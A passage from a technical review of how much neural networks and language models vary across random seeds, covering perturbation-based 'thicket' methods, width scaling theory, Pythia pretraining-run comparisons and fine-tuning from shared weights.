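Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced RandOpt's gains and then obtained most of them without changing the weights. A language model gives every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) a score, called a logit, before it chooses one. The researchers added a random number to each token's logit and kept the same numbers for every question. Each set of numbers made a "copy" of the model that might slightly favour one word over another wherever both were plausible. They selected the best 50 sets and took a vote, as before.

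A matched comparison across 28 model-task combinations found no statistically significant difference between altering a model's weights and biasing its outputs in 22 of them. Biasing the outputs did better in three and worse in three. On Countdown, the OLMo 3 model with 7 billion weights scored 66.6 percent unaided, 91.8 percent with noise in its weights, and 91.6 percent with noise in its outputs. Taking a vote over 50 answers sampled from the unaltered model gave 92.0 percent, so for this strong model, voting accounts for the gain and altering the weights adds nothing. Selection mattered for weaker models, whose unfiltered answers were too unreliable to vote on.

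Dufour and colleagues also offer an explanation for the match. Small changes to the weights have to act through the logits. At the noise level RandOpt uses, a linear approximation of the effect on the logits predicted about 90 percent of the token choices that the noise changed.

If a thicket contains real experts, some single copies should do well alone. In *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Yang and Kasneci (2026) report results for the best single copy separately from those for the vote. They also combined many successful alterations into one new model. The table gives accuracy on Countdown in percent, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method, for comparison.

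| Model | Original | Best single copy | Vote of 50 copies | Combined into one model | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion weights | 6.7 | 9.1 | 52.7 | 26.2 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 10.0 | 10.4 | 58.4 | 36.9 | 35.3 |
| OLMo 3, 7 billion | 64.8 | 74.4 | 85.0 | 78.9 | 69.0 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 10.8 | 10.7 | 63.6 | 42.3 | 9.9 |

OLMo's best copy is clearly better than the original model, but Llama's best copy, picked from thousands, is no better than the original. That makes it hard to call the Llama copies experts, even though 50 such copies together reach 63.6 percent.

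The selected copies scored well partly because of luck on the examples used to select them. In Dufour and colleagues' tests of OLMo on Countdown, the best copy gained 11 points on those examples and 2.4 on new ones. In *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?*, Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues (2026) replaced blind sampling with a search that uses earlier scores to choose where to look next, and ran into the same problem. In one run on GSM8K, the candidates' scores on the selection examples kept rising, from about 80 to 88 percent, while test accuracy stayed at about 68 percent.

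Still, the reply leaves much of Gan and Isola's argument unrefuted. Dufour and colleagues tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, and they say that useful structure may exist near pretrained weights even if the gains don't depend on it. In Gan and Isola's own analysis of GSM8K, using a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights, 19.0 percentage points of RandOpt's accuracy came from putting correct answers into the required format and 12.3 from solving problems that the original model got wrong.

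Zhang and colleagues had already found evidence of this structure. Dufour and colleagues compared the directions of the best 50 alterations in pairs and found them no more alike than random ones. But in a space with billions of dimensions, two random directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, even if both are useful, so comparing pairs can miss what a whole group has in common. Zhang and colleagues split the best alterations into two halves and asked whether both halves varied along the same few directions. The overlap exceeded chance in all 25 combinations of model and task, though a shared average direction appeared in only 10 of them. The models they built by combining alterations beat the originals by 8.1 points on average, so better single models lie close to the pretrained weights, though a single random guess rarely finds them. Their gains may still come from shifted outputs.

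Cendra and colleagues found an even rarer solution in one of their ten runs with a Qwen2.5 model of 3 billion weights. It scored 34.5 percent on Countdown, compared with an average of 19.7 percent across the ten runs. They searched again, including within the same small subspace of the weights, but did not recover the region where it lay.

A frozen model with biased outputs is still a different function from the original, and adding the bias amounts to changing a few weights in the last layer. If a fitting set is a set of functions, each variant is a separate member. The reply changes our idea of what the members are like, since many differ in word preferences and answer format, and these differences are weak evidence about whether a model pursues a different goal.

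### From random noise to gradient training

Random alterations could still indicate which solutions training reaches if training tended to end up where good solutions take up the most room. Mingard and colleagues found some support for this in small networks, where the labellings most common among random draws of well-fitting weights were also most common among SGD runs. But their draws had to fit all the training data, whereas a thicket member only has to beat the original model on a benchmark, which can be a low bar, as the table above shows. On the 3-billion-weight Qwen model, the best single altered copy scored 10.4 percent, while PPO reached 35.3 percent. If the fitting set included only models within a few points of the best available one, it would exclude that copy.

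Gradient training also finds solutions that random noise misses. On Countdown, Zhang and colleagues report that the best single noise-perturbed copy of the smallest Qwen model scores 4.8 percent, while PPO reaches 14.8 percent. Training may therefore be able to reach many solutions even when they are sparse around a small model, and training runs may still end at similar solutions when they are dense around a large one.

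Density also measures volume, not the number of distinct solutions. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) illustrate this difference in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*. They repeated the random search on GSM8K with 18 models, making 300 altered copies of each and checking whether the best 20 still beat the original on new questions. Twelve of the models had at least one copy that did, and on average about a fifth of the 20 passed.

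They also froze each model and used gradients to train one vector per layer to produce nine behaviours, such as answering in a given language. Each vector is added to the model's internal activity in the same way for every input. They stretched and rotated these vectors until the behaviour faded, to measure how wide a region produced it. Random search succeeded more often where the region was wide, finding a working copy for none of the behaviours in the narrowest quarter of regions and for 17 percent in the widest quarter.

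If solutions are compared by the behaviour they produce, a wide region can be a single solution. Density can therefore rise while spread falls, because a larger model may just have a wider region that every training run reaches.

Gröger and colleagues ran a small, direct test of this. They trained three vectors for each behaviour, each from a different seed, and blended them in pairs. Even at the worst point on the line between two vectors, the blend typically kept 99 percent of the gain, so the separately trained solutions lay in one connected region. However, every run started from the same pretrained model, and the score covered only the behaviour being trained. For example, two vectors that both make a model answer in French could still produce different answers.

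## Why wider networks give more similar results

Mathematically, wide networks should give similar results even when they start from different random weights, because each layer combines the contributions of many units, and their random differences mostly cancel.

The simplest case is a network with one hidden layer whose output is the average of its N units:

f(x) = (1/N) × [ h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_N(x) ]

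Here hᵢ(x) is what unit i contributes on input x. Suppose the units behave as independent draws from one distribution with variance s². The variance of their sum is then Ns². Dividing the sum by N divides its variance by N², so across seeds

Var f(x) = Ns² / N² = s² / N

The table applies this with s = 1. For the last column, we assume that the network answers "yes" when its output is positive and that, on some borderline input, its output is roughly normally distributed across seeds with a mean of 0.05.

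| Width N | Variance across seeds | Standard deviation | Chance that two runs disagree on the borderline input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.0039 | 0.0625 | 33 percent |
| 4,096 | 0.00024 | 0.0156 | 0.1 percent |

Making the network sixteen times wider cuts the standard deviation to a quarter, which is enough for almost all runs to agree on this input. Runs would still split evenly at any width on an input whose average output is exactly zero. Greater width therefore shrinks the set of inputs on which runs disagree, but may not eliminate it.

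The units start out independent, because the training program draws each unit's weights separately. Training then couples them, because each unit's update depends on the error of the whole network. But in a wide network, that error reflects an average over many units, so it is nearly the same in every run. The other units' starting values therefore barely affect the training signal that each unit receives.

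*Dynamics of Finite Width Kernel and Prediction Fluctuations* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2023) calculates how much predictions vary with the starting weights in networks of any depth, using a physics-style derivation rather than a formal proof. At infinite width, each unit follows an independent draw from a single random process, and the network's predictions don't depend on the starting weights. At large finite widths N, the variance of the predictions is proportional to 1/N.

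One test of the theory used 1,000 two-layer networks of 256 units, each trained on the same single example. The variance of their predictions on that example rose early in training, then fell to zero as the networks fitted it. On a test input, the variance never fell to zero. Fitting the data therefore removed the differences between seeds only on the training example, so agreement on other inputs has to come from width or something else in the training procedure.

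### How the output is scaled

The result depends on dividing by N. If the network divides the sum by √N instead, the variance is Ns²/N = s² at any width, so an untrained network's random function is as large with 4,096 units as with 256. Training changes this function on the training inputs but can leave part of it in place elsewhere. When the network divides by N, positive and negative contributions cancel before training begins, so a very wide network starts close to zero everywhere.

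The scaling also determines how much each unit changes during training. Under the 1/√N scaling, the output changes by a fixed amount when every unit shifts by about 1/√N. Units therefore change less in wider networks, and at infinite width they keep their initial random features, which researchers call "lazy" training. Under the 1/N scaling, with the learning rate raised to match, units have to change by an amount that doesn't shrink with width, so even an infinitely wide network learns new features. Maximal update parameterization (μP) extends this scaling to transformers and other architectures.

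This matters for the argument from scale because modern networks learn features, so a theory of lazy networks could make the right prediction for the wrong reason. Feature learning also lowers the spread further in Bordelon and Pehlevan's two-layer networks, where the final test predictions varied less across seeds when the units changed more.

### Tests at realistic widths

Vyas, Atanasov and colleagues (2023) ran the main test of the theory on real tasks in *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales*. They trained networks of many widths under μP, mostly showing each example once. They compared the networks' predictions on individual test items, since two networks with the same average loss can make different mistakes. For each image or hidden word, they measured how far each network's score for the correct answer was from the widest network's score. This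 distance shrank steadily as width grew. The table gives the widths at which networks came close to the infinite-width behaviour.

| Data | Network | Approximate width needed | Length of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-5m, five million small images | ResNet-18, an image classifier | 128 | One pass |
| ImageNet, larger photographs | ResNet-18 | 512 | Four passes, with heavily altered images |
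| Wikitext-103, Wikipedia text | Transformer with four layers | 4,000 | One pass |

Harder tasks needed wider networks, but all these widths are within the range that developers use. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has a width of 12,288, for example. Internal representations also became more alike. Ito and colleagues found that sufficiently wide networks can be linearly connected without reordering their units.

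The agreement across widths depended on μP. Vyas and colleagues set up small image classifiers so that the lazy scaling and μP gave identical training at a width of 128, then widened them. Under the lazy scaling, the wider networks learned more slowly, and they approached their infinite-width limit more slowly than under μP. In transformers with the standard parameterization, a learning rate that worked at small widths was too high at large ones, and the widest models failed to learn. A claim that wider models vary less therefore needs to specify how the other settings change with width.

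Most of the gap between narrow and wide networks came from width rather than seeds. Averaging the outputs of several networks removes the variance that comes from their starting weights. If seeds explained the whole gap, an average of many narrow networks would do as well as one wide network, but it did worse. Vyas and colleagues call the remaining gap the bias of narrower width, and at small widths it was much larger than the variance. Narrow networks with different seeds can therefore agree fairly well with one another while all differing from a wide one. The experiments are strong evidence that a common limit exists, but less direct evidence of how much width reduces spread.

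On ImageNet and Wikitext-103, narrow networks matched the wide ones early in training but then fell behind, and wider networks matched each other for longer. The same happened with versions of GPT-2 trained on web text. Late in training, the loss still approached a limit as width grew, but the rate varied by task and differed significantly from the theory's prediction of 1/N.

Repeating the data also weakened the agreement. When the networks made many passes over 200,000 images, their losses on the training images still differed between seeds and between widths, even at the largest widths tested. These losses were close to zero, so the differences were small in absolute terms, and on test images both differences tended towards zero. When half the labels in a smaller dataset were replaced by noise, the variance was much larger, and some averages of narrow networks performed better than averages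 of wider ones.

### When seed variance limits performance

A small variance can still account for most of a model's remaining errors. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) trained networks to compute a polynomial from varying numbers of examples. For each setting they trained 400 networks, one for each combination of 20 training sets and 20 sets of starting weights. They asked when more than half of the test error came from the starting weights.

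On this task, the error of an infinitely wide network falls as 1/P², where P is the number of examples. The variance across seeds is about 1/N, where N is the width. The two cross at a P proportional to √N, so a network sixteen times as wide reaches the crossover at four times as many examples. Beyond that point, more data helps little, but averaging the outputs of several seeds helps a lot. Stronger feature learning delayed the crossover.

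On most practical tasks, error falls more slowly with data. If it falls as 1/√P, then by the same reasoning the crossover occurs at a P proportional to N², so a network sixteen times wider reaches it with 256 times as much data. At either rate, the share of error due to seeds grows as the infinite-width error shrinks, so very accurate models may have a tiny spread and still make mostly different mistakes.

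### Why variance can rise before it falls

Widening a very narrow network can increase the variance first. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, derived this for a linear network whose first layer is random and stays fixed. With unlimited data and almost no penalty on large weights, their formula for the variance reduces to

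variance = γ(1 − γ) for γ up to 1, and 0 above that

where γ is the number of hidden units divided by the number of input features. Since the data are unlimited, all this variance comes from the random first layer. A layer with fewer units than input features preserves only some directions in the input, and the seed determines which. With 100 features, the variance is 0.09 for 10 units, 0.25 for 50 and 0.09 again for 90. From 100 units on, every seed preserves everything and the runs agree. The curve has the same shape as p(1 − p) in the earlier example of a solution that only some runs find, although here it comes from lost information.

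With less data, the peak in variance can move. Other theoretical work puts it where the number of units equals the number of training examples, which is about where the model becomes just able to fit its data. This peak helps to explain "double descent", in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. Yang and colleagues also found the bell-shaped variance curve in real image classifiers, and label noise made the peak higher. But they trained each copy on a different sample of the data, so their measurements combine the effects of the sample and the seed.

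In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) separated the variance due to random seeds from the variance due to the training sample. For each width, they trained 100 networks with one hidden layer, using ten seeds on each of ten samples of training data. Once the networks were large enough to fit their data easily, the variance due to seeds fell as width grew, while the variance due to the sample rose slowly and levelled off. Networks trained on different data could therefore still differ, however wide they were.

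They also trained networks on 80 noisy points from a wave. The learned curves differed visibly at a width of 15 and nearly coincided at 10,000. These networks used the default starting weights of PyTorch, a common software library, so the decline in seed variance is not limited to μP.

Neal and colleagues prove an upper bound on the variance across seeds that is inversely proportional to the number of weights. However, the proof assumes that every run ends with the same values for all the weights that matter to the task. This is close to assuming that there is only one solution to reach, so the experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

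Language models trained on each example only once never fit their data exactly, so it is hard to tell which side of such a peak they are on.

### Whether training erases its starting point

Factors other than width can also make the starting weights irrelevant. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) trained small ResNets on CIFAR-10, keeping the architecture fixed and varying the scale of the random starting weights by a factor of 25. They used ten seeds per setting and compared average test accuracy across scales.

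| Training procedure, with batches of 128 images | Gap between the best and worst starting scale |
|---|---|
| Plain SGD with a low learning rate | 26.5 points |
| Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight | 4.3 points |
| SGD with a higher learning rate and a strong penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| Standard well-tuned SGD recipe | 0.0 points |

All the plain SGD networks in the first row learned more than 99.5 percent of the training images. Extending their training from 300 to 5,000 passes hardly changed the gap, so undertraining alone does not explain it.

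A network with two weights shows how this can happen. Let its output be a × b × x, and let the training data require ab = 1. Infinitely many pairs fit, including (1, 1) and (2, ½). If training follows the gradient in very small steps, a² − b² never changes, so the starting weights determine which pair training reaches. A penalty on large weights steadily shrinks a² − b² towards zero, which removes this dependence on the starting weights. Larger steps and random batches also reduce the dependence, and Adam reduces it faster. Das and colleagues found that the total strength of these effects over training predicted the loss of dependence much better than the number of passes through the data did.

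Every solution of the two-weight network computes the same function, so the starting weights affect only the final weights, but in the ResNets they also affected behaviour. The study did not vary width, test language models, or compare different seeds at the same starting scale. Two sets of networks with equal average accuracy could also still disagree on individual images. But the results give reason to doubt that a small, simply trained network shows how much modern networks vary between runs, even apart from the difference in size, because modern training procedures usually include the ingredients that remove this dependence on the starting weights.

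### Limits of the averaging argument

The derivation covers the starting weights but not the order of the data. An unusual batch pushes all the units at once, so averaging over more units doesn't cancel its effect. When Vyas and colleagues averaged networks over seeds, they gave every network the same batches in the same order. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, varying the data order alone produced most of the variation in final loss. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce the effect of data order, but increasing width alone doesn't necessarily do so.

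Developers also make models deeper as they make them wider, and greater depth tends to make results less similar. In Bordelon and Pehlevan's deep linear networks, random variation accumulated from layer to layer. Yang and colleagues found that deeper image classifiers had lower bias but slightly higher variance.

The 1/N result also assumes that training time stays fixed as width grows. Vyas and colleagues explicitly make no claim about increasing both together, as developers do. Choosing a fair point of comparison is difficult too. When Bordelon and Pehlevan trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, the wider ones had a higher variance after the same amount of training, because they learned faster, but a lower variance at equal training accuracy.

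The amount of data raises a similar problem. In their two-layer model with unrelated training examples, variance grows as P/N, where P is the number of examples and N is the width, and the approximation breaks down once P is comparable to N. Language models train on far more examples than they have units in a layer, yet wide ones give similar results for much of training. This suggests that the approximation holds for more examples when they overlap a great deal, as real ones do, than when they are unrelated.

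The difficulty is more serious when training amplifies small differences. Suppose two features predict the labels equally well, and a slight lead for either one makes training favour it further. An infinitely wide network could stay balanced between them, but a finite network of width N starts with a random imbalance of about 1/√N. If the imbalance grows as e^t, where t is training time, it reaches full size at t = ½ ln N, which is 2.8 for 256 units and 4.2 for 4,096. Making the network sixteen times wider therefore only delays the imbalance, and two runs may still end with different features.

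General guarantees have the same weakness. Older bounds on the gap between finite and infinite networks grow exponentially with training time, as Glasgow, Wu and Bruna (2025) explain in *Propagation of Chaos in One-hidden-layer Neural Networks beyond Logarithmic Time*. For example, at t = 10, a bound of e^t/N is still above 5 for 4,096 units, which is useless for outputs of around 1. They prove a much better bound, under which the width needed grows only as a power of the training time and the number of input features. Their proof covers only networks with one hidden layer and needs a stability condition, roughly that disturbing one unit has little effect on the others on average. The theory therefore gives the strongest guarantees when training does not amplify small differences. It is not known whether training amplifies the differences that matter for a model's goals.

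Some differences between seeds persist. *Shortcut Before Circuit* (2026) reports experiments on how models resolve conflicting information in their context, with three seeds at each of 25 settings. At one setting, the gap between the highest and lowest scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.882 in the earlier part of the period examined and 0.884 in the later part. At settings where all three seeds scored above 0.99, the small remaining gaps shrank. The experiments don't test width, but they show that further training doesn't always bring diverging runs back together.

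Networks that agree on one property may still differ on others. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) measured how often one can prove that small changes to an input will leave a network's answer unchanged. Across ten seeds, this figure had a standard deviation of 28.8 percent, and the best and worst seeds were 83 points apart. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of ImageNet classifiers, where accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 percent across 50 seeds.

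Finally, even when the variance between runs is small, a rare run can differ greatly from the rest. A variance of 1/4,096 could mean that every run differs slightly from the average, or that one run in 4,096 differs by 1 and all the others are identical. Such an outlier would be almost impossible if the network's units were independent, but training couples them, and Bordelon and Pehlevan acknowledge that their leading terms do not capture the complete distribution. They trained eight networks per width on CIFAR-10, and a sample of that size would not include such an outlier 99.8 percent of the time.

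## Whether larger language models agree more across pretraining runs

Pretraining the same language model from scratch several times and comparing the results is a more direct test than the averaging argument. The few researchers who have done this made different comparisons.

Average scores are the crudest way to compare models. Two models that each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly may be right about the same 60 or share as few as 20 correct answers. Comparing their answers question by question would show this overlap but miss differences in confidence, since a model that gives the right answer a probability of 51 percent gets the same mark as one that gives it 99 percent. The most detailed comparison covers the whole probability distribution over the next token.

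### Agreement between whole distributions

Much of the evidence comes from the fifty Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues also tested. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) describes these runs, which trained models with 14 to 410 million weights. All the runs used the same 300-billion-token collection of English text, but the seed changed both the starting weights and the make-up of the training batches.

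Fehlauer and colleagues took five of the ten seeds at each size and compared their predictions on 4,662 tokens of held-out text. Their measure, written here so that larger values mean more disagreement, is

D = average of Σ p_a(w | c) × ln [ p_a(w | c) / p_b(w | c) ]

The sum covers every possible next token w, and the average covers contexts c and pairs of runs a and b. D is zero when all runs assign the same probabilities.

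The loss fell almost continuously during training, but D went through four phases:

- Until about step 16, D hardly changed. The models still gave every token nearly the same probability.
- Between steps 16 and 256, D fell sharply. All the runs were learning how common each token is, and they mostly ignored the context.
- Between steps 256 and 2,000, D rose sharply. The runs began to use context, and each did so in its own way.
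- From about step 2,000 onwards, D slowly fell again. This phase began at about the time the models formed induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current text and copy what came next.

Model size mattered most in the last phase, when the runs of larger models became similar again faster. The runs of the smallest models hardly converged in this phase, and after 128,000 steps of training on the same text they were about as far apart as when they started. That starting distance is less than total disagreement, because untrained models all make nearly uniform guesses. Fehlauer and colleagues found similar phases on a test of grammar, and the later phases also appeared in repeated runs of BERT.

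The learning rate differs between some of the sizes, which could make size appear to affect agreement when it doesn't. However, the three smallest sizes share a learning rate and still differed in how closely their runs agreed, so the learning rate can't be the whole explanation.

### Why better models can disagree more

The loss can fall while D rises, because the loss measures how far a model's predictions are from the distribution that produced the text, while D measures how far the models are from one another. As an invented example, suppose a text contains two equally common contexts, A and B. The next word is "yes" 90 percent of the time after A and 10 percent of the time after B, and otherwise it is "no". The excess loss in the table is the loss above the lowest level any model could reach.

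| What the runs have learned | Run 1's probability of "yes" after A and B | Run 2's probability of "yes" after A and B | Excess loss of each run | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only how common each word is | 50%, 50% | 50%, 50% | 0.37 | 0 |
| One context each | 90%, 50% | 50%, 10% | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| Both contexts | 90%, 10% | 90%, 10% | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, both runs have halved their excess loss by learning different things, so they now disagree. For comparison, Fehlauer and colleagues' examples of mid-range tokens had a divergence of about 0.41.

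In the last row, both runs match the data distribution exactly, so they must match each other. Real models never match it exactly, but a low loss still limits how much they can disagree. If each of two runs has an excess loss of r, their probabilities for a given next word differ by at most √(2r) on average. This limit is 0.2 when r = 0.02, and cutting r to 0.005 only lowers it to 0.1. The limit applies only to the kind of text that the loss was measured on.

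The larger Pythia models may be closer to the case in the last row. Fehlauer and colleagues suggest that a model may need to reach a certain size before it can learn a stable distribution.

The runs agreed well on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", but much less on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they ended training further apart than they began. Even at 410 million weights, the runs were no closer on nouns at the end of training than at the start. High average agreement can therefore come mostly from words that carry little of a text's content.

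### How quickly disagreement shrinks with size

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, fitted a curve to the size trend. They pooled several models by averaging their log probabilities, then compared the loss of the pooled model with the average loss of its members. The difference is a measure of spread, because

average loss of the members − loss of the pooled model = average KL divergence from the pooled model to each member

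Pooling the predictions of several runs lowers the loss only if those predictions differ. The fitted curve in *Pre-training under infinite compute* puts the loss of a single model with 300 million weights at about 3.60. Pooling more and more such models, which differed only in their seeds, would lower the loss to an estimated 3.34, while a single model of unlimited size would reach only 3.43. The runs had evidently learned different things, although they all trained on the same 200 million tokens. Each model saw this tiny dataset many times, so the gain may be smaller in ordinary pretraining.

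Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested several families of models on web text from August 2026, to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. They found that spread falls as a power of model size:

spread ∝ (number of weights)^−γ

The table shows what their exponents imply for three sets of models that differ only in seed. DataDecide is a collection of models trained on various datasets, including C4 and Dolma.

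| Models | γ | Spread left after tenfold growth | Growth needed to halve the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 0.200 | 63 percent | 32 times |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 0.162 | 69 percent | 72 times |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 0.152 | 70 percent | 96 times |

The paper reports an exponent of 0.138 for Pythia in one place and 0.200 in another. Small models trained for the paper to predict single characters had even lower exponents, of about 0.08 to 0.12.

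Larger models do agree more, but the effect is much weaker than the averaging argument would suggest. Under that argument, the variance across seeds is inversely proportional to width. The number of weights in a transformer grows roughly with its depth times the square of its width, so the variance should fall with the number of weights with an exponent of about 0.5 if depth stays fixed, or 0.33 if depth grows in proportion to width. The measured exponents are all well below these values, so something other than the random starting weights is probably making the runs differ. The order of the data is one candidate.

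In the character-level models, adding training text beyond about 25 bytes per weight also did little to reduce the spread across runs. The spread fell more slowly on tokens that were hard to predict, so those tokens accounted for a growing share of it.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also estimated the error that all the runs share, which pooling cannot remove. This shared error fell faster than the spread as models grew. For Delphi, its exponent was 0.326, so a model a hundred times larger would have about 22 percent of the shared error but 40 percent of the spread. Larger models would disagree less, but a larger share of their remaining error would depend on the seed. The size of this shift is uncertain because the calculation needs an estimate of how unpredictable text is.

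### Answers to individual questions

For answers to multiple-choice questions, the Pythia runs show less sign of growing agreement. Van der Wal and colleagues compared each run's answers with those of seed 0, using Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for identical answers and 0 for agreement at chance level. Between runs, it peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, fell to about 0.5 by step 10,000, and stayed there until the end of training. If chance agreement is 25 percent, as it is when guesses are spread evenly over four options, a kappa of 0.5 means two runs give the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Van der Wal and colleagues report the kappa of about 0.5 for the models in general and do not describe a rise with model size.

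Meanwhile, each run's answers kept getting closer to its own final answers, which differed from those of the other runs. This matches the high end of Hubinger and Hebbar's scale of path dependence.

Another comparison of the same fifty runs does show a size trend. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) measured how much attention each part of a text receives in each run, and compared this with the average of the other nine runs of the same size. Agreement rose from 0.78 at 14 million weights to 0.95 at 160 million, then fell slightly to 0.94 at 410 million. Models can therefore become more similar in where they attend without their answers becoming similar to the same degree.

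Two of the ten largest runs, seeds 3 and 4, were outliers. Their loss spiked during training, and their accuracy ended more than two standard deviations from the average for their size. None of the forty smaller runs was an outlier by this test. If size made no difference, two outliers among fifty runs would both fall in the largest group less than 4 percent of the time. This is weak evidence that larger models are more prone to such failures. Fehlauer and colleagues' sample includes seed 3, which is in four of their ten pairs at 410 million weights. Including it probably makes their largest models look less alike.

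Van der Wal and colleagues also ran three tests of how models handle gender, and the results varied a lot between seeds. They blame the tests, which are small and contain poor questions, and doubt that the models' biases really differed so much. So variation across seeds can come from noisy measurement as well as from differences between the models.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) found, at a somewhat larger scale, that refusal rates on individual prompts correlated across pretraining seeds at 0.78 for models with 150 million weights, 0.77 at 300 million and 0.81 at one billion. The correlation therefore changed little as model size increased nearly sevenfold.

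### Scores of larger models

For models with more than one billion weights, the evidence is mainly benchmark scores. *Physics of Language Models* trained models with 1.3 billion weights on 100 billion tokens and found that changing the seed could shift their accuracy by 2 to 4 percent. Large differences remained when every run used the same data order and only the starting weights varied. Scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short passages, were relatively stable.

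The three-billion-weight models in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* look much steadier in their overall scores, which were 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds. Each score combines ten benchmarks, so differences between seeds partly cancel. The seeds differed more on narrower tests.

| Test | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 54.3 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
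| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 32.0 | 33.4 | 34.0 |
| BLiMP (grammar), all parts | 79.7 | 80.2 | 81.3 |
| BLiMP, words such as "any" and "ever" | 58.5 | 66.1 | 66.5 |

The eight-point gap in the last row may not be a lasting difference between the models, because scores on this part of BLiMP also fluctuate between checkpoints of a single run.

In the same study, a brief warm-up on artificial bracket languages before pretraining raised the overall score by 1.7 to 1.9 points with every seed. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) tried a similar warm-up on models with 253 to 884 million weights and found that it often helped with one seed and hurt with another. These smaller models also trained on only 655 million tokens, compared with 21 billion, and used batches of 32 sequences instead of 512, so the difference in results may not be due to size.

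The largest comparison is by Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*. They trained ten models with 7 billion weights on 210 billion tokens, varying only the starting weights. The scores were quite stable on most benchmarks, but stable scores are weak evidence that the models gave the same answers.

To see why, suppose that every run gives the same answer to four-fifths of the questions on a benchmark and has an independent 50 percent chance of getting each of the others right. For any two runs, one will then be right and the other wrong on about half of the remaining fifth, or a tenth of all the questions. The last column of the table shows how much the scores would vary in this case.

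| Benchmark | Questions | Average score | Measured standard deviation across seeds | Standard deviation in the invented case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 70.1 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 76.9 | 0.41 | 0.52 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 39.7 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| COPA | 100 | 78.8 | 2.15 | 2.24 |
| MMLU, answering with a letter | 14,042 | 25.9 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| MMLU, choosing among the full answers | 14,042 | 37.5 | 0.22 | 0.19 |

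The models could have disagreed on a tenth of the questions, even on HellaSwag, where the scores hardly moved, but other patterns could produce the same measured values. COPA looks ten times less stable than HellaSwag, but its smaller number of questions alone could explain this.

The exception is the version of MMLU in which models answer with a letter. The models were still at chance level on it, and a preference for one letter would change many of a model's answers at once. When the models chose among the full answers to the same questions, the standard deviation fell by more than half. Question format can therefore affect the standard deviation more than a large difference in model size does.

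According to van der Wal and colleagues, Madaan and colleagues did not release these models, so others cannot check how far the models' individual predictions agree. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared Qwen2.5 models with Qwen3 models of similar size, but those differ in training data and methods as well as seeds. Direct evidence about pretraining seeds is therefore limited to models of up to about one billion weights for individual answers, and up to 7 billion for scores.

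## What starting from shared pretrained weights fixes

Developers rarely pretrain a large model more than once, but they often fine-tune the same pretrained weights many times.

Fine-tuning usually changes a model only a little. The pretrained weights already lie in a region of low loss, and the model has many of the features that the new task needs. Each run mostly adjusts how the model uses those features, so the random seed has less effect on the final solution.

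A model with a single weight w shows why the starting point can matter. Let the loss be (w² − 1)². The two solutions are w = 1 and w = −1, and the loss rises to 1 between them, at w = 0. Training in small steps leads to the solution on the same side of zero as the starting weight. If the starting weights vary randomly around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.1, the runs split evenly between the solutions. If pretraining has already moved the weight to 0.5, random differences of the same size almost never change which solution a run reaches. The weight would have to shift down by more than five standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten million.

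This works only because pretraining left the weight well to one side of a ridge in the *new* task's loss. Pretraining could determine most of a network and still leave it close to a ridge in some respect that pretraining never tested. Large enough steps could also move a run that starts at 0.5 across the ridge.

### Fine-tuned pairs and pairs trained from scratch

Most later work on this question builds on an experiment with image classifiers. In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on chest X-rays, photographs, clip art or quick sketches. They compared pairs of these networks with pairs trained on the same images from random weights.

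There was generally no barrier between two fine-tuned networks. For the photographs, both lay in a region where the error rate averaged 21.1 percent and typically differed from that average by only 0.4 points. Networks trained from scratch had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. To avoid a barrier, the shared starting point therefore has to be a trained one. This agrees with Frankle and colleagues' finding that copies of a network end in the same basin only if they separate after some training.

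The fine-tuned pairs also had more similar features. The table gives CKA scores on the chest X-rays, where 1 means matching representations.

| Part of the network | Two fine-tuned networks | Fine-tuned network and pretrained original | Two networks trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 0.67 | 0.62 | 0.002 |
| Block 1 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.009 |
| Block 2 | 0.61 | 0.29 | 0.0004 |
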